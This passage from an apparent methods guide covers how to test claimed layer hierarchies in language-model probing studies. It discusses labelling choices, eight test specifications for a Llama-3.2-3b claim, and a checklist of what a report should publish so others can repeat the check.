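The study does not claim a layer hierarchy, but its best layers show why anyone deriving one would need more checks. In the 42-layer Gemma model, the best probes were at layer 10 for ignored errors, layer 23 for all three behaviours and layer 28 for followed errors. In a 28-layer DeepSeek model, the corresponding layers were 9, 24 and 20, so the last two tasks swapped places. They would also swap in Gemma if the layer for followed errors were chosen by a linear probe's AUROC, which peaked at layer 22, instead of an MLP's accuracy.

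The labelling method, which was not among the four checks, had a much larger effect. Accuracy on the three behaviours was 99.9% with labels from a keyword rule, because those labels partly reflected which kind of error had been inserted. It fell to 75.0% on the same activations with labels from a language model judge. If there are two defensible ways to label the texts, both belong on the list of specifications.

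### The smallest useful test of the Llama hierarchy

Bogdan's claim about Llama-3.2-3b is that single objects peak before pairs, and pairs before analogies. Eight specifications would test the most doubtful choices:

- Classifier: a linear SVM with C tuned at each layer, or a difference of means
- Token: the word that Bogdan reads, or the last word of a short phrase added to every text
- Number of texts: all that are available after balancing the classes, or 100 for every task

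The other settings stay fixed: standardised activations, grouped folds, equal classes and AUROC. The tasks are the object properties with at least 50 positives, the object-scene pairs and the hard analogies. The object-scene pairs need yes-or-no labels, so the researcher can label the highest-rated pairs "yes" and the lowest-rated pairs "no". For the smaller size, she can take one valid text and its invalid partner from each of the 50 analogies.

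She should also add the shallow two-word property that Bogdan did not test: whether the object and the scene start with the same letter. She can then check whether a late peak for pairs is evidence of abstraction.

Finally, she should bootstrap the SVM on all available texts with Bogdan's original tokens. Objects will probably still peak before pairs. She probably won't be able to tell whether pairs peak before analogies, because the reported peaks are close together and 50 analogies give noisy scores. In that case, writing more analogies would help more than adding classifiers.

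### What others need to repeat the check

A report on a layer hierarchy should include:

- the exact model version, and whether layer 1 means the activations before or after the first layer
- the texts, their labels, the groups and the fold of every text
- the token position, and how the researcher combined tokens if there were several
- the number of positives and negatives in training and test data for each property
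- the classifier's software class and version, with every setting, including defaults
- the scaling method, the values of C tried, and the value chosen at each layer
- the score, the rule for finding a peak, and the rule for ties
- every specification that was run, and every one that was excluded, with the reason
- the random seeds and the code
- the score of every layer in every specification.

Researchers often publish only the peaks or a plot, but the last item takes little space. In the invented study, it is 3,456 scores averaged over folds. A reader could use them to replace the peak layer with a threshold or a range of good layers and check whether the order still holds, without training any probes.
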